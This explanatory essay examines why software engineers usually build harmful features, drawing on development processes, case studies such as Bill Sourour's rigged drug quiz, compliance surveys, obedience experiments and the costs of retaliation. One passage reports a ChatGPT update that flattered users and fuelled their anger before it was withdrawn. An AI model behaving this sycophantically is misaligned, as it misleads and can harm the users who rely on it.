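# Why engineers who are asked to build harmful features usually comply, and what makes refusal or escalation more likely

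## What happens when an engineer is asked to build something harmful

Software engineers are usually employees who build what other people ask for, and some of those requests trouble them. A manager may want an app that tracks its users' movements without telling them, a cancellation page so tedious that customers give up, or software that picks targets for a weapon. Each of these can be a harmful feature, which means software that the engineer asked to build it, or informed outsiders, expect to hurt users or third parties. The definition covers both lawful and unlawful software, but it excludes accidents such as bugs, because nobody asked the engineer to create them.

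Most engineers who are asked to build a harmful feature seem to do it, though the evidence for this is thin. They do so partly because they hear about the feature only after other people have made most of the decisions.

### From business goal to release

Suppose a company is losing subscribers. Its executives set a goal, such as halving cancellations within a year. A product manager, who decides what the product should do, turns the goal into a requirement that customers who want to leave must first click through three screens of offers. The requirement becomes a ticket, a short written task in the team's tracking system, and an engineer picks it up. She writes the code, a colleague reviews it, and someone releases it to customers. Larger firms involve more people. *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, describes a traditional sequence that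 runs from product managers through architects, engineers and testers to release teams and operations staff. Ownership changes at every handoff, so what reaches the engineers is "several steps removed" from the original intent.

Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, sort the decisions behind a product into four levels, using a care robot for elderly people as their example. Society decides whether robots should care for elderly people at all, a company decides whether to make one and how to earn money from it, a project team decides what it should be able to do, and developers decide how to build it. They admit that this is a considerable simplification. Still, by the time a developer gets a task, the company has decided to go ahead, and she has only some leeway over how to build the product. If the robot monitors its patient by video, for example,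 she may be able to protect the footage or design the robot so that it stores none. Gogoll and colleagues add that a developer who realises that the people above her may have overlooked a major ethical issue must check whether they did.

Executives can stop a feature by dropping the goal, and a product manager can drop or rewrite the requirement. Once the work reaches the ticket stage, an engineer's power depends on the company. In *The Daily Development Cycle*, Holland describes a regulated business where an engineer may reject a work item and return it with feedback to the product owner (the person responsible for what the team builds). This process is meant to clarify and refine the work, but an engineer could also use it to raise an ethical objection.

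Code review gives a second engineer the chance to object to a harmful feature, because someone other than the author must approve a change before it joins the shared code, but the questions reviewers routinely work through are about code. At Google, whose engineers have described the practice in a book, a change needs three approvals, though one person often gives all of them. A colleague confirms that the code does what its author claims, an owner of that part of the codebase agrees to take it in, and someone trained in the programming language's conventions checks the style. Owners ask whether the code will be easy to maintain and whether the team has the expertise to look after it. No reviewer has to ask whether customers should sit through three screens of offers, but any reviewer may, since Google's written standard lets reviewers reject even well-designed code if it adds a feature they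 don't want in the system.

People deciding whether to release a product tend to go by measurements. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such decision, about an update to the model behind its chatbot, ChatGPT. The company tested the update with automated evaluations, safety checks, hands-on sessions with in-house experts and a trial on a small number of users. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the scores looked good and the trial users liked it, so OpenAI began the release on 24 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company withdrew it within days. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered a harmful feature, but the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and the experts' unease counted only as advice. OpenAI has since promised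 to treat such problems as grounds for holding back a launch.

Coding agents, AI systems that write and change software on their own, now do much of the work between the assignment of a task and its review. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review) a month in June 2026. In the process Anthropic recommends, a product owner accepts the specification, an engineer approves the agent's written plan, and the agent writes the code. Human reviewers then judge intent and risk, and Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* includes the advice that a human owner should approve every change. This could bring reviewers closer to asking whether a feature should exist, if they actually examine the changes. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an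 AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests in their GitHub sample were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable share for human-written changes was 21.5%, though they warn that such comparisons can reverse under other, equally defensible ways of counting. An engineer who objects today may do so by withholding approval from a plan or a finished change, rather than by declining to write the code, as she would have a few years ago.

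### Unlawful, lawful but harmful, or contested

The objections an engineer can raise to a request depend on the type of request. In 2018 BCS, the British Computer Society, asked its members for anonymous accounts of ethical dilemmas at work, and it published them almost unedited in *Real Life Ethical Dilemmas* (2019). The contributors volunteered and nobody checked their stories, so the collection gives a sense of the range of cases but not of how common each one is.

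Some requests are unlawful. One member wrote of being told to break the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's hacking law, by using valid credentials to access company data, and to break European data protection law "numerous times". An engineer who gets such a request can point to a statute. What legal protection objectors have mostly covers this kind of case.

Other requests are lawful but harmful. A member described an employer that was installing software on every employee's laptop that would capture everything the user opened and scan every file on the disk. This may be legal, depending on the country and on what staff have agreed to. If it is, an engineer who objects has to argue that the software is harmful, and the manager can truthfully reply that the lawyers don't object.

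Reasonable people disagree about some requests. Staff at one university debated whether to accept research money when the weapons industry could use the results. They decided to accept it as long as the research was not itself weapons development, but some colleagues never agreed. Military software often causes this kind of disagreement. One engineer thinks she is helping to defend her country, while a colleague wants no part in killing. If he declines, he is asking his employer to accommodate a conviction that his colleagues may not share, rather than correcting anyone's mistake.

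Berenbach and Broy (2009), in *Professional and Ethical Dilemmas in Software Engineering*, point out that something criminal in one place may be legal in another, and that engineers can break the law without realising it. They also think the cases that make headlines typically grow out of a chain of small lapses. For example, a sales manager promises an impossible date, a project manager draws up a schedule to match, and the lead developers go along with it, yet no single request looks like an order to do harm.

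### What the engineer can do

The ethics committee of the IEEE, a worldwide association of engineers, once wrote advice for members who disagree with their employer on ethical grounds. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the IEEE has since taken the advice off its website, but *Ethical Dissent*, a teaching page on ComputingCases, preserves the main points. The committee advised engineers to catch problems early, raise them at the lowest level of management that can deal with them, keep records from the start, and be sure the issue is important enough before going further. These steps follow a ranking of options by how much the engineer risks, and a fuller version of it looks roughly like this.

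1. Comply silently. This costs the engineer nothing at work. A BCS member who learned that a computer company was selling machines to the apartheid government in South Africa feared for colleagues' livelihoods as well as a job, did nothing, and has "had to live with this decision" since.
2. Object and comply. The engineer says what is wrong and then builds it. This is still compliance, which means building the thing requested, with or without voicing an objection first. An objection can be quite pointed. Another BCS member, told verbally to make illegal copies of some software, asked for the instruction in writing with the manager's signature. The manager declined.
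3. Propose a safer design. This takes time and some goodwill, and it can remove the harm altogether. It works best where the harm is a side effect, as with the care robot's video. Where the harm is the purpose, as with the three screens of offers, a safer design is a different product and the manager will notice.
4. Quietly do poor work. The engineer stalls, or builds the feature badly. It is cheap until someone finds out, and then it looks like incompetence or sabotage. Nobody learns that there was an objection, and bad code can hurt users in ways of its own.
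5. Ask for reassignment. The engineer's hands are clean, at the price of seeming difficult, and the ticket goes to a colleague.
6. Refuse. Refusal means declining to do the work while remaining an employee, openly and to the person who asked. One BCS member refused to copy text from a web page and pass it off to a client as original work, and reported discrimination and bullying afterwards.
7. Escalate. The engineer takes the objection to someone inside the organisation with more authority than the person who gave the instruction. That means going over a manager's head, and it can misfire. When Margaret Goodearl complained about chip testing at Hughes Aircraft, her contact in the personnel department simply told her supervisor.
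8. Report outside, to a regulator, a court or the press. *Ethical Dissent* includes the warning that an engineer who does this will almost certainly be unable to stay in the job, even with a legal right to it.
9. Resign. The income stops, and so does any influence over the feature. A BCS member whose manager wanted substandard equipment installed, so as to guarantee future repair work, left the company that day.

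The order isn't fixed. An engineer with another offer in hand may find it easier to resign than to refuse and stay.

Whistleblowing can overlap with the responses on the list. It means disclosing suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, and it is internal or external depending on whether that person is inside the organisation. An engineer who escalates a suspected crime is therefore an internal whistleblower, although *Ethical Dissent* uses the word only for those who go outside. An internal channel is a defined route for raising a concern within an organisation, with a recipient, a procedure and a duty to answer, so Goodearl's contact in personnel did not count as one.

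The main risk of the later steps is retaliation, meaning any penalty for objecting or reporting, from a poor review or a lost project to dismissal or blacklisting. Employment in the United States is at will by default, so an employer may dismiss a worker for any of the many reasons the law does not forbid.

It is also hard to back away once a product is late or the company has announced it, which is why the IEEE committee wanted objections early. But engineers often don't learn exactly what a feature does until they are building it.

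### Bill Sourour's quiz

In 2000, Bill Sourour was 21 and the youngest developer on his team at a marketing firm in Toronto. Sixteen years later, he wrote about one of his projects there in *The code I'm still ashamed of*, an essay on freeCodeCamp, a site for people learning to program. Many of the firm's clients were drug companies. Canada strictly limits the advertising of prescription drugs to the public, so these companies ran websites that offered general information about symptoms. Sourour's project was one of these sites, for a drug aimed at women, and its style made it clear to him that the client was targeting teenage girls. The site included a quiz that recommended a treatment.

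The written requirements for the quiz listed the questions and possible answers, but no rule for turning answers into a recommendation. Sourour asked the account manager, who emailed the client and came back with a rule that every set of answers should lead to the client's drug, unless the visitor was allergic to it or already taking it. Sourour coded the quiz that way. When the project manager tried it, she thought it was broken because it kept giving the same result. He explained that the requirements called for this, and she said "Oh. Okay. Cool," and left.

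The client was delighted and invited the team to a steak dinner. That day a colleague emailed Sourour a news report about a girl who had taken the drug and killed herself. Severe depression and suicidal thoughts turned out to be among the drug's main side effects. Sourour still went to the dinner, though his colleague stayed away. His essay relies on his own memory, doesn't name the firm or the drug, and includes nothing that connects the girl with the website. It is still an excellent account of how such a request feels to the engineer who receives it.

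Sourour regarded the quiz as marketing and was sure it was legal. Someone who knew the advertising rules might have been less sure, since the site posed as neutral information. The quiz counts as a harmful feature because an informed outsider would have expected harm from it, though Sourour felt no qualms while he wrote the code. The client wrote the rule, the account manager got it from the client, Sourour programmed it and the project manager let it through. This looks very much like a case of diffused responsibility, in which each person feels less responsible because many people contribute to one outcome. Sourour now calls developers "one of the last lines of defense". His own part supports this in at least one way, because he had to ask what the quiz should do with the answers before he could program it.

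He complied without objecting. He could have objected at very little risk when the project manager came to his desk, since she had just noticed the problem herself. He could also have proposed a quiz that offered several treatments or displayed the sponsor's name, but the client would probably have said no because the quiz's whole purpose was to steer visitors to the drug. Quiet sabotage would have failed because the project manager tested the quiz and reported anything that looked like a fault.

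If Sourour had asked for other work or refused outright, the firm could have given the rule, which was very simple, to another programmer. The replacement argument holds that refusing is therefore pointless, because someone else would do the same work. On this view Sourour was not pivotal, meaning that his own choice would not have changed the outcome, given what everyone else did. That may be true, but the project manager would have had to hear his reason for refusing.

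Escalation might have helped more, because the firm's founder was a medical doctor, who could have seen sooner than a 21-year-old programmer why a rigged quiz about a prescription drug was dangerous. Reporting the quiz to a regulator would have been harder for someone who believed that no one was breaking the law.

Sourour resigned soon after the dinner, but by then the client already had its website. The only patient he is known to have warned is his 19-year-old sister, who had been prescribed the same drug. He phoned her the day after the dinner and told her to stop taking it, and she did.

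## How often engineers comply, and how far the figures can be trusted

Sourour coded the quiz without objecting, and nobody knows how many programmers in his position would have done the same. Companies don't publish how many harmful features they ask for or what happens to each request. Researchers have mostly asked developers to imagine a request and predict how they would respond. The share who say they would simply go ahead ranges from about 1% in one survey to 74% in another, and much of that difference probably comes from what each survey asked developers to imagine.

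### The Silicon Valley survey

*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2026) examines how the beliefs of people who write software affect democracy. For the study, the research firm RIWI surveyed 421 developers in the San Francisco Bay Area by smartphone in 2024. RIWI asked what they would do if they "felt pressure to restrict certain human freedoms or liberties" in their work, giving the example of a request for "a security feature that could be used to surveil citizens". Of those surveyed, 74% said they would still implement it, and the other 26% said they would refuse or escalate.

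The sample wasn't random, as Miklian and Hoelscher acknowledge in the preprint of their article, posted in October 2025, where they ask readers to treat the results as exploratory. They also give no response rate. In a random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 74% would be about four percentage points either way, so chance could hardly have turned a minority into such a majority. But if developers who worry about surveillance were unusually keen to answer, or unusually wary of a stranger's questions on their phone, the true figure for the Bay Area could be well outside that range.

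Developers at social media and advertising technology firms were the most willing to build the feature, and over half of them chose the answer "I would do it without significant objection". Those in enterprise software and education more often said they would resist. The results don't include the number of people in each group, so the margin of error for each group can't be calculated. If 60 of the 421 worked in social media or advertising, for example, the margin of error on "over half" would be about 13 points even if the sampling were perfectly random.

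Few of these developers seem to have been indifferent. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and about 80% agreed that software developers face ethical issues. But regret isn't evidence that they complied with a request to build something harmful, because a developer can also regret a well-meant product that customers misused or one that only colleagues worked on.

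### What the 74% includes

The 74% probably includes both engineers who would build the feature without significant objection and engineers who would object first. One of the survey's answers was "I would do it without significant objection", which suggests there was another for people who would object and then do it. The difference matters because an objection gives the manager a reason to think again, even if the engineer then builds the feature. The questionnaire should settle whether both answers were offered, but Miklian and Hoelscher have removed it from the preprint's appendix and provide it only on request. They also offer the full dataset to anyone who wants it, but don't link to it.

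IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports the figure less carefully. It says most engineers "would turn a blind eye", which fits only those who would keep quiet. It also describes the example as a security feature "that surveils citizens", whereas respondents considered one that *could be used* to surveil them. That includes a lot of ordinary security software. A system that records who enters a building, or who logs in from where, could help an employer catch a thief or help a government follow a dissident, and some of the developers who said yes may have been thinking of the first kind of use.

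The 26% is also a mixture, because an engineer who escalates may lose the argument and then write the code. Some of the objectors within the 74% might have persuaded their managers to drop the idea. The survey records what people say they would do when they receive the request, so the share of surveillance features that would get built could be higher or lower than 74%.

Miklian and Hoelscher apparently had a better question available, one about real events. In describing their method, they list a question about whether an employer had ever pressured the respondent to build a feature in a way that might restrict rights or freedoms, and how the respondent had reacted. Their results section gives figures for the imagined request but not for this question.

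Miklian and Hoelscher did not measure why developers would comply. They write that it is "possibly due to job pressure, a sense of duty", or a belief that someone else would do the work anyway. These conjectures are sensible, but the survey provides no evidence for them, so support has to come from elsewhere. They also call refusal and whistleblowing "rare", which is hard to reconcile with their own 26%, unless they mean that many people who say they would refuse never do.

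### Surveys that point the other way

Six years earlier, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had surveyed a far larger group. Over 100,000 developers took its annual survey in January 2018, which included questions on ethics for the first time. Stack Overflow's *The 2018 Developer Survey Results are Live* (2018) reported that "only tiny fractions" of developers would write unethical code. Computer Weekly's *What would coders do in ethical grey areas?* reported that 58.5% would not write it, 36.6% said it would depend on what it was, and 4.8% would. The magazine's own summary was that around 40% would consider writing code for unethical purposes, which differs from Stack Overflow's because it counts those who said it would depend together with those who said they would.

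The respondents were less decided about what to do after finding an ethical problem in code. The largest group, 46.5%, said it would depend on the problem, while 35.7% would report it only within the organisation, about 13% would report it publicly, and 4.6% would not report it. Asked who is responsible when code serves an unethical purpose, 57.5% named upper management, 22% the person who had the idea, and just under 20% the developer who wrote it. So many people who say they would refuse to write such code would not hold the developer who wrote it mainly responsible.

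Developers in Switzerland gave similar answers. The industry group behind the label "swiss made software" asked them year after year about morally questionable work, and in its *ethics & technology trends* for 2021, 63% said they would refuse it, the same share as in 2019 and 2020. This consistency suggests that the question reliably gets the same answer from Swiss developers, but they could have misjudged what they would do in all three years. About half (53% in 2021) said they would raise their concerns inside the company. The share who said they would refuse was higher than in the Swiss surveys when CodinGame, a site where programmers solve coding puzzles, ran its own survey around the beginning of 2019. In CodinGame's *Coding Philosophy*, 79% said they would turn down a request to code something they considered unethical.

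Employees of large technology companies were more willing when the question named a product. Blind, an anonymous chat app for employees, asked its users whether they would create AI software for the police. FedScoop's *Many workers at AI companies have reservations about law enforcement use* reports that respondents largely feared misuse of the technology, but slightly more than half of those at Microsoft, Google and Amazon were willing to build it. FEDagent's *Tech Company Employees Express Concerns Over Law Enforcement AI* reports 3,826 responses from seven companies.

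| Survey | What respondents had to imagine | Would do it | It depends | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodinGame | Coding something they considered unethical | not given | not given | 79% |
| swiss made software, 2021 | Morally questionable work | 1% | 32% | 63% |
| Stack Overflow 2018, via Computer Weekly | Writing unethical code | 4.8% | 36.6% | 58.5% |
| Blind, via FEDagent | Creating AI software for law enforcement | 36% (Apple) to 58% (Microsoft) | not given | not given |
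| Miklian and Hoelscher, 2024 | Pressure to restrict freedoms, such as a request for a security feature that could be used for surveillance | 74% | not given | 26% (refuse or escalate) |

### Why the surveys disagree

In the top three rows of the table, developers were told that the work was wrong, or at least questionable, and only had to say whether they would do it anyway. Tasks at work rarely come with that description. Sourour thought the quiz he was building was legal marketing software, so he could have truthfully told Stack Overflow at the time that he would never write unethical code. Engineers may say they would refuse unethical work and still usually comply on the job if they seldom judge their own tasks to be unethical.

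Blind's question named a customer and left the moral judgement to respondents, about half of whom said yes. Miklian and Hoelscher's question falls somewhere in between. It mentions a restriction of freedoms, which sounds bad, but gives a fairly innocent example. It also assumes that the developer is under pressure, which is realistic but might make compliance easier to admit, since respondents could blame the pressure.

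The option of answering "it depends" explains only part of the gap. Even if every undecided Stack Overflow respondent would have written the code, compliance would be about 41%, still far below 74%. The same assumption gives about 33% for the 2021 Swiss survey.

Stack Overflow surveyed students and hobbyists as well as professionals. About a quarter of its respondents were enrolled in college or university, and over half of those who gave their professional experience had five years or less. A student with no manager risks nothing at work by refusing a hypothetical order. But students can't explain the whole difference either. Even if they made up a quarter of those who answered the ethics question and all of them said no, about 45% of the other respondents must also have said no, compared with the 26% in the Bay Area who would refuse or escalate. Silge (2018), in *Public Data Release of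 Stack Overflow's 2018 Developer Survey*, warns that the sample doesn't perfectly represent the world's developers, and that groups already underrepresented in technology made up an even smaller share of respondents than of the workforce.

The surveys also differ in place and date. The Bay Area developers answered in 2024, after the Stack Overflow and Swiss surveys, and in one expensive region where a few large companies shape industry norms. Attitudes may have changed in the meantime, but no one seems to have asked comparable developers the same question in both periods, so we can't separate a change in attitudes from a change in wording. Wording looks like the bigger influence, mainly because the answers closely match how plainly each question described the work as wrong.

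### Newer surveys

*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) comes closer to measuring what happens in practice. In its survey, 123 participants said that the software they worked on had ethical issues, and 75 of them (61%) felt that others valued their opinions on the subject. When 116 people answered a question about how often such opinions had influenced the final product, 24 said "Rarely" and 7 said "Never", while nearly three quarters reported more influence. Participants who often gave input to senior colleagues also tended to report more influence (a rank correlation of 0.585, where 1 would be a perfect match). This may be because speaking up gets results, or because people speak up mostly where their bosses already listen.

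These answers don't give a compliance rate. A developer who got a feature softened may have built the softer version, and one whose bosses ignored her may have built the original or declined to build it. But many people in this survey spoke up about the product and believed it had some effect, so engineers who comply may not do so silently.

*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) covers an earlier stage, when computer science students in Canada and the United States are looking for jobs. One of its questions is about a technology company whose products damage people's mental health. Students could answer that this didn't concern them, that they would avoid teams known to do such damage directly, that they would avoid any team that might do it, or that they would not apply to such a company at all. These options allowed for answers between yes and no. The students also marked the answer they thought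 their field would give, which is a useful check because people are often franker about their peers than about themselves.

Job choice could also explain part of the Silicon Valley result. If the students with the strongest objections never apply to social media companies, the developers who work there will be more willing than average to build a troubling feature, even without pressure from their employers. A survey of current staff would also miss people who refused by not applying. Miklian and Hoelscher suggest instead that social media developers may rationalise their work by telling themselves that the benefits or inevitability of the task outweigh their discomfort, but their data fit both explanations.

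### What people predict and what they do

The surveys of imagined requests all depend on developers knowing how they would behave, which psychologists have good reason to doubt. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017), in *On the dynamics of disobedience*, describe an experiment on Dutch university students that they had published with Paul van Lange in 2012. Each student came for what seemed to be a writing task. The experimenter then asked the student to write a message, which would benefit him personally, persuading others from the same college to join a separate study of his. He made clear the dangers of that study, which involved sensory deprivation, and said he intended to hide them from the recruits.

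A student could write the message, refuse, or report the experimenter to an ethics committee. To report him, the student had only to tick a box on a form that set out the rules on protecting participants from psychological harm, and put it in a mailbox. Of the 149 students in the final sample, 77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported him. When the researchers described the situation to another 138 people and asked what they would do, only 4% thought they would comply.

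The result holds even when students who suspected the act are counted. The researchers excluded 11 of the original 160 participants for being suspicious, but if all 11 had refused, compliance would still have been about 72%. The researchers found no statistically significant differences in personality or background between those who obeyed, refused and reported. But with only about 35 people in the last two groups combined, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

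Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s had already found such a gap between prediction and behaviour. Psychiatrists expected about 1% of participants to give the strongest electric shocks, and 65% did. The gap makes the "would not" column of the table look doubtful. The 4% of the Dutch group who expected to obey is close to the 4.8% of Stack Overflow respondents who said they would write unethical code, perhaps because both groups were considering an openly wrong request with nobody in front of them waiting for an answer. If Stack Overflow's respondents misjudged themselves as badly as the Dutch group did, the 58.5% who said they would not write such code is a poor guide to how many would refuse at work.

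The 77% is based on what Dutch students did minutes after meeting the experimenter, while the 74% is a forecast by employed Californians about a much vaguer request, so the first figure doesn't confirm the second, even though they are close. Most of the students obeyed despite having no job to lose, so fear of dismissal can't be necessary for compliance. An engineer has more at stake than the students did, but she also has more options. She can think about the request overnight, ask a colleague, or propose a different design, and the students could do little of this with a few minutes and a blank screen.

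Compliance in the laboratory also depends heavily on the request. *Defying unjust authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010) describes an earlier experiment in which participants were told to make increasingly hostile comments to another person whenever that person failed a trial. Only 30% continued to the end. They saw the abuse happen and get worse at each step, whereas the Dutch students would never have to meet the people they were recruiting. Most software engineers are in a position closer to the Dutch students', because they rarely see the people their work affects. That is a reason to expect more than 30% of engineers to comply, but nobody has tested this on them.

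### How much "usually" can bear

Most engineers would probably build a harmful feature if the request was lawful or arguable, it came from someone with the authority to make it, and the victims were out of sight. Most of the Bay Area developers said they would, and people generally have little to gain by exaggerating their own compliance. Miklian and Hoelscher point out that respondents may have given the answers they thought desirable, which would more likely have inflated the 26% than the 74%. The Dutch experiment also suggests that some who promise to refuse would not. But developers who pictured a harmless security feature inflated the 74%, and we can't tell by how much, so the evidence doesn't support an estimate more exact than a majority.

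The evidence is much weaker for other kinds of request. None of these surveys separates plainly illegal orders from legal ones, and only Blind's comes close to covering military or police work. A developer who would build a login tracker might well refuse to help a weapon choose its targets. The 74% is a share of people facing one imagined request, so it doesn't measure how often each engineer complies or how many of the harmful features companies ask for get built. Managers choose what to ask and whom to ask, and a manager who expects a refusal may go to a more agreeable engineer or never make the request. Real requests would then be refused even less often than a survey of all developers suggests, and a count of refusals would miss some of the objectors' influence.

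## Job pressure: what an engineer risks by refusing

Unlike the Dutch students, an engineer who refuses has a job to lose. How much losing it would hurt depends on her savings, visa and shares, and on how quickly she could find another job. Two engineers on the same team can therefore face very different risks by refusing the same request.

### The expected cost of refusing

An engineer can estimate her risk by multiplying two quantities:

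*expected cost of refusing = probability of retaliation × loss if it happens*

The expected loss from refusing is the average loss across many engineers in the same position, most of whom may lose nothing. It includes the pay an engineer misses while looking for work, any drop in pay afterwards, and her unvested shares, which her employer has promised but which she receives only if she stays until a set date.

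Suppose a senior engineer with ample savings and a junior one on a work visa both refuse to build the same feature, and dismissal is the only retaliation they could face. The figures in this table are purely illustrative.

| | Senior engineer | Junior engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pay | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Months needed to find a new job | 3 | 9 |
| Missed pay | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| Unvested shares lost | $20,000 | $60,000 |
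| Cost of having to leave the country | none | $50,000 |
| Total loss | $80,000 | $200,000 |
| Probability of dismissal | 10% | 20% |
| Expected cost of refusing | $8,000 | $40,000 |

The expected cost of refusing is about 12 days' pay for the senior engineer and four months' pay for the junior engineer. Even if both had a 10% chance of dismissal, the junior engineer's expected cost would be $20,000, or two months' pay.

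The expression leaves out savings, which matter a great deal. It treats a one-in-five chance of losing $200,000 as a certain loss of $40,000. That is reasonable for someone who could absorb the full loss, but it understates the risk to a junior engineer with little saved. If she has $15,000 in the bank and spends $5,000 a month, she runs out of money six months before her next job starts.

Retaliation can also be milder than dismissal. To include milder outcomes, the engineer has to multiply the cost of each outcome by its probability and add the results. If the junior engineer also had a 30% chance of a poor review that cost her a $10,000 bonus, her expected cost would rise by $3,000, to $43,000, of which $40,000 would still come from the chance of dismissal.

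People seem to respond to this kind of risk. In a survey experiment from Sussek's University of Chicago thesis, LGBTQ+ respondents were more willing to report misconduct during Pride Month. Their answers suggested that they were less worried then about retaliation, their reputation and hostile reactions from the public. An engineer who is thinking of refusing a task has similar worries, though refusing isn't the same as reporting misconduct.

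### Engineers who objected

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked engineers about real requests that had troubled them. They recruited through Twitter, Stack Overflow's blog, programmers' message boards, software-ethics messaging channels and an in-person developer meetup. The survey ran from May to August 2022 and drew 115 responses, 102 from North America or Europe. Respondents had been coding for an average of 17 years. The researchers then interviewed 21 of them, typically for about 40 minutes, about what they had done and what had made it easier or harder.

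Participants volunteered because they had a concern to describe, so the study can't show how often engineers object or how often employers punish them for it. People who built what they were told to and thought no more about it probably didn't reply. Most of the interviewees were contractors, worked for firms that sell to other businesses, or wrote software for companies outside the technology industry. Only one worked at a "Big Tech" company at the time. The study does describe in detail how the risk looks to engineers who face it.

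One interviewee worked on software that checked whether properties qualified for insurance. He was told to round down their GPS coordinates, which would have wrongly denied some people cover. He had lost belongings in a flood himself, and he suggested that the software give a third answer, "maybe", for properties on a boundary, so that someone could check them. The client cut him off, said she didn't care and told him to do it. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, so he quit.

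The same man got a very different response when he reported a problem in software that simulated construction cranes. After several well-publicised crane accidents, everyone was nervous about the simulations, and the company ran a big investigation that traced the problem to a data entry error. Both of his objections were about bad data harming people, but the company already wanted correct crane simulations, while the insurance client had asked for the rounding. The risk of retaliation seems to depend at least as much on whether the objection gets in the employer's way as on how serious the harm is.

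An engineer on hospital software risked being fired over an update that management wanted to rush out and that the engineer thought would endanger patients. The engineer told the manager "you are going to have to write me up or fire me", and management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. An ultimatum like this forces the manager to choose between the feature and the engineer, so it works best when the engineer is hard to spare and the manager can easily give way, for example by delaying an update. An interviewee at a payday lender, who objected to the whole business, expected its founders to reply "Alright, leave, I guess." Another interviewee thought that ultimatums from a group work better because a company can't withstand losing many people at once, though employers have dismissed group protesters too.

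Some engineers found less risky ways to object. One respondent moved to another project, and said seniority and the wide choice of other work made this possible. A machine-learning researcher feared that facial identification, which picks one person out of many, would lead to biased surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too understaffed to build it, and persuaded them to switch to verification, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person. This got him most of what he wanted, and probably kept his risk low because he didn't ask anyone to agree with his ethics.

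When Widder and colleagues asked what had made it harder or easier to act, respondents often mentioned money. Those who found it harder mentioned supporting a family, high prices and needing the job to survive. Those who found it easier mentioned being single, having little debt, or having enough savings to drop a client. One interviewee no longer needed the pay because his father had died and left him life insurance money. The insurance engineer's parents had promised not to let him become homeless. Another interviewee said that people with dependants or medical conditions can convince themselves that they have no real choice. If he is right, financial pressure may also affect whether an engineer thinks she is doing anything wrong.

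For some immigrants, losing a job can mean losing the right to stay in the country. The same interviewee explained that Indians on the H-1B, a US visa for skilled workers that depends on having an employer, often have very little time to find new work before they must leave, so they end up taking whatever is available. He said he would leave a job only if he had another lined up. An engineer in that position can refuse a request and hope to keep the job, but resigning in protest is close to impossible.

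Several participants also worried about what former employers would say about them. An interviewee in humanitarian aid raised a concern while his contract protected him from dismissal, but the director told him that the aid sector was small and his career there was pretty much over. Changing industries isn't easy either. A respondent who wanted to stop building war simulations found that experience in building them appealed mainly to other companies that did the same work. An engineer who objects to a whole industry may therefore take longer to find acceptable work than one who objects to a single feature.

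The expression also leaves out the emotional strain of objecting. One interviewee spent weeks in bed with serious depression after a failed attempt to raise a concern. The insurance engineer called his confrontation with a client one of the most terrifying moments of his life. In later jobs, he tried not to get too involved so that it would be easier to leave. These people volunteered to talk about their distress, so they may have been more distressed than most. Still, an engineer might reasonably want to avoid a conversation like that even if she were certain to keep her job.

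### How often employers retaliate

The best-known figures for software engineers come from a Survation poll of 280 engineers on 25 October 2023, commissioned by Engprax (2023), a Scottish firm that sells software audits and investigations. Of these engineers, 53% had suspected wrongdoing at work, and 75% of those who had reported it said they faced retaliation the last time they did so. Among those who stayed silent, 59% cited fear of retaliation from management and 44% cited fear of retaliation from colleagues. According to ITPro's *Workplace retaliation is stopping software engineers from speaking out over malpractice*, a quarter feared social rejection and 16% said their organisation had no procedure for reporting.

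Engprax has a commercial interest in the finding, because companies worried about hidden problems in their software are its potential customers. Survation did the polling, which is some reassurance. The published margin of error of about six percentage points is for the full sample. Only about 148 of the engineers had suspected wrongdoing, and fewer than that can have reported it. If half of them did, the margin on the 75% who faced retaliation would be about ten points, even with perfect random sampling. A clear majority would still have faced retaliation, but the extrapolation in Engprax's announcement to roughly 145,000 engineers across the UK looks far too precise.

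Engprax's headline figure of 75% doesn't separate dismissal from milder retaliation, so it shouldn't be used in the expression as the chance of dismissal. If most of these engineers lost a bonus or a pleasant project, the probability is high but the loss is small. Reporting wrongdoing also accuses somebody, which may provoke a stronger reaction than declining a task, but a refusal leaves the manager with unfinished work.

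In the same poll, 52% of the engineers agreed to a great extent that being able to provide for their families was important in their jobs, the highest share for any item, and 51% said the same of delivering highly reliable work. Engineers who care about both will find it hard when a manager makes them choose.

### Careers after whistleblowing

Stronger data on what happens to employees after they object come from other industries. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines lawsuits filed under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the government and keep a share of the money recovered. Of 897 employees who had complained inside the company before suing, 37% reported being fired, 16% harassed, 10% threatened and 6% demoted. Another 7% quit, and only about 20% described no retaliation.

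These figures almost certainly overstate the risk for an engineer who raises an ordinary objection. A company that listened and fixed the problem would seldom end up in court, so the sample consists largely of complaints that went badly. The figures also rest on employees' own accounts of their treatment, made in lawsuits against their employers. An earlier study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that 82% of employee whistleblowers had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed, but it covered only 17 people.

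Dey and colleagues looked up 89 of the whistleblowers on a professional networking site. The average gap before the next job was 1.1 years overall and 1.4 years for rank-and-file staff. The next job was as good or better in 52% of cases and worse in 10%, while 21% became self-employed. More than a third changed industry. These outcomes are less bleak than the usual picture of a ruined career, though people whose careers never recovered may be less likely to keep a profile.

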